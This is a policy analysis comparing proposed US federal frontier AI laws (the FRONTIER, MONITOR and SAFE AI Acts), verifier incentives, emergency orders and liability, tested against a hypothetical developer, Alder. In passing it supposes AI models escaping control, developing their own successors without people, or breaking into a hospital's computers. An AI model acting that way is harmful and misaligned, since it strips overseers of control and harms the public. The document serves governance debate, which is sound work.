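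The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department, and that competition between them will improve their work. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a different reason not to simply pay CAISI to run the tests. It says that adequate tests do not exist yet, because nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and that somebody has to develop that science quickly.

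But there may not be enough specialists either. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that there is not yet an independent market for this kind of checking, so government should do it first and hand it over gradually, keeping the power to act if a private checker fails. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the security clearances to replace government reviews, which matters for a model that might help build a biological weapon.

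Payment is a harder problem. The developer chooses the verifier, and the July text also lets large developers pay for their audits. If only five companies were in the very large tier, a verifier that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its possible clients. The standard it applies also leaves room for judgment. Honest verifiers might disagree about whether faster medical research outweighs a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack, and a developer would have a strong reason to hire one that thought it did.

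The bill tries to give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. A cautious verifier will therefore put faults in writing. But the threat works only for faults that somebody later discovers, and a verifier might earn several years of income from a client before then. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

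This design reduces one kind of self-classification because someone outside the company assesses how dangerous its models are. It does not apply to a company that never enters the very large tier, so Alder would not have to hire a verifier.

### A power to designate anyone who poses the risk

A residual power lets officials regulate a company that none of the ordinary categories covers. The European Commission has this power over general-purpose models below its compute threshold. Such a power can close almost any gap in a definition, including gaps nobody foresaw.

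Its weakness is the discretion it gives officials. If a statute let the Commerce Secretary designate "any developer whose activities threaten public safety", neither Alder nor a university laboratory could know in advance whether it was covered. The Secretary might designate a company that had criticised the president and leave a donor's company alone, and a court would have little basis for ruling either choice wrong. Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 raised some of these worries because the department gave no public reasons. For this reason, ARI wants penalties to be beyond the reach of "political whims".

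Very precise criteria bring back the original problem, because a list of dangerous capabilities can omit one. A better compromise is to define the harm broadly and the procedure tightly, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. The Secretary could restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a term the bill defines much as the state laws do. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in court.

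Such an order could cover Alder's internal model, because the power extends to even the lowest tier. But someone would first have to tell the Secretary about the model, and the bill makes verifiers responsible for that warning. Alder has no verifier.

The emergency power also does not apply below 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even though the same clause requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If researchers found that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could shut down power stations, officials would need a new statute to bring its developer into the category.

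The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose, as it might have wanted to in June 2026. But this protection covers only frontier models, so Commerce could still send a sudden letter about a smaller model, which could leave a small developer with fewer procedural rights than a large one.

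### The three federal bills

Targeted News Service dates the MONITOR Act's introduction to 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a draft. Its outline came out on 19 November, the same day Trahan announced her changes to the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Releasing an advanced model | Deploying a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
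| Regulator | New Commerce official, with licensed private verifiers | New Commerce regulator, with independent verifiers | Commerce, with government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to stop a model | Temporary emergency orders, including for internal use | Refusing approval for release | Blocking release, and emergency orders to halt |
| Stronger state laws | Survive, under Trahan's changes | Survive | Survive |

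The FRONTIER column mostly describes the July text. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan had published only a summary of her revised version as of 29 November, so the thresholds could still change. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the revision would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Alder's engineers are moving towards this, but the new duties would help only if they applied below the large tier.

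FRONTIER's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It includes loss of control over a model even if no one is hurt, so a developer might have had to report break-ins like those of summer 2026. That would depend largely on the meaning of "loss of control," which the bill's list of definitions omits. The Institute for Security and Technology warns about such omissions. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still hadn't settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

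Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators inside the company would test each model before the company's staff could use it. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

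This is the only one of the three bills under which Alder's model would be examined before it started work, if the bill covers Alder. The sponsors say the bill is about frontier AI, but their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), sets no threshold for size, spending or capability. If the final text borrowed California's $500 million revenue test for its main duties, Alder would escape them.

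Timing is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Alder could train and use several more models in that time.

Congress may pass none of these bills in their current form. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could end up in a final law. Trump, who could veto a bill, has resisted anything that might slow the industry down.

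### Relying on sector regulators and liability

Some critics oppose creating a frontier category at all. They would rely on existing regulators, because a bank regulator already knows how a faulty model could harm a bank and a vehicle regulator knows how one could crash a car. Liability law would cover the rest. It has no compute threshold or list of approved techniques, so a developer cannot avoid it by training a model differently. If Alder's model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue without first proving that Alder was a frontier developer.

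Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulating uses is as light a burden as its supporters suggest. Every business that uses a model in a regulated way has to comply, and many may decide that adopting AI is not worth the trouble. A dental practice that wants software to sort job applications, for example, has less money for lawyers than OpenAI. This compliance burden is a reason to be careful with use-based rules, but not an argument against liability, which costs a careful dentist very little until something goes wrong.

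The larger problem is that no one would inspect Alder before harm occurs under either approach. Alder sells nothing to banks or carmakers, so no sector regulator has a reason to inspect it. It may also be unable to pay for the damage it causes. If its model caused $3 billion of damage and Alder had $200 million left, the victims would recover less than seven cents on the dollar. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen liability by making developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against other people. This would worry Alder's lawyers and might lead its investors to ask better questions, but victims still could not recover more than the company has.

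Liability and advance supervision work well together because courts can deal with the many small harms that no official predicted, while a regulator concentrates on the few harms too large for a developer to pay for.

### The cost of covering too many firms

A broad category can spread a regulator's staff too thin, even if every duty in it is reasonable. A regulator with 60 experts and ten developers to watch can assign six experts to each. If cheaper computing brings the number of developers above the threshold to 120, each expert has to watch two, and most of the newcomers will have models well behind the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a widening category would draw officials away from the most worrying systems at a time when few people in government understand them.

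A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praises the July bill's link to research spending for sparing smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. The bill also protects smaller innovators by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but never lower them.

But covering a harmless company only wastes some of its money on paperwork every year, whereas missing a dangerous one usually has no consequences but occasionally leads to disaster. It therefore makes sense to apply light duties widely and reserve burdensome ones for fewer companies. A two-page notice that a company has trained a large model and is using it internally would take Alder an afternoon. The FRONTIER Act has tiers of this kind, but only large developers must report catastrophic risks from internal use. That is probably the most useful duty to extend to the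 lowest tier, because officials need the information before they can use any of their stronger powers.

### Alder under each design

The table shows what would happen to Alder before anything had gone wrong.

| Design | Does it cover Alder? | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending-based rule | Yes, if the threshold is below $500 million a year | Check its security and its internal use |
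| Register of models, triggered by training | Yes | Learn that the model exists and ask questions |
| FRONTIER Act's register and verifiers | No | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | Yes | Halt internal use, if someone tells them of an imminent risk |
| Licence before release, as in the MONITOR Act | No | Nothing |
| Test before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act draft | Probably, depending on the final definition | Test the model before staff use it |
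| Residual designation | Yes, once officials know about it | Impose whatever duties the statute allows |
| Sector regulators and liability | Only liability, after harm | Nothing |

Alder is still fairly easy to find, because it spent $1.5 billion and filled a data centre for more than a year. If it had instead distilled an equally capable model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for $50 million, neither a spending rule nor any part of the FRONTIER Act would have covered it. A register or a test before internal use would have covered it only if the threshold were low enough to include many harmless models. Officials could still have designated it, but only after hearing about the model from an employee, a data centre operator or a victim.
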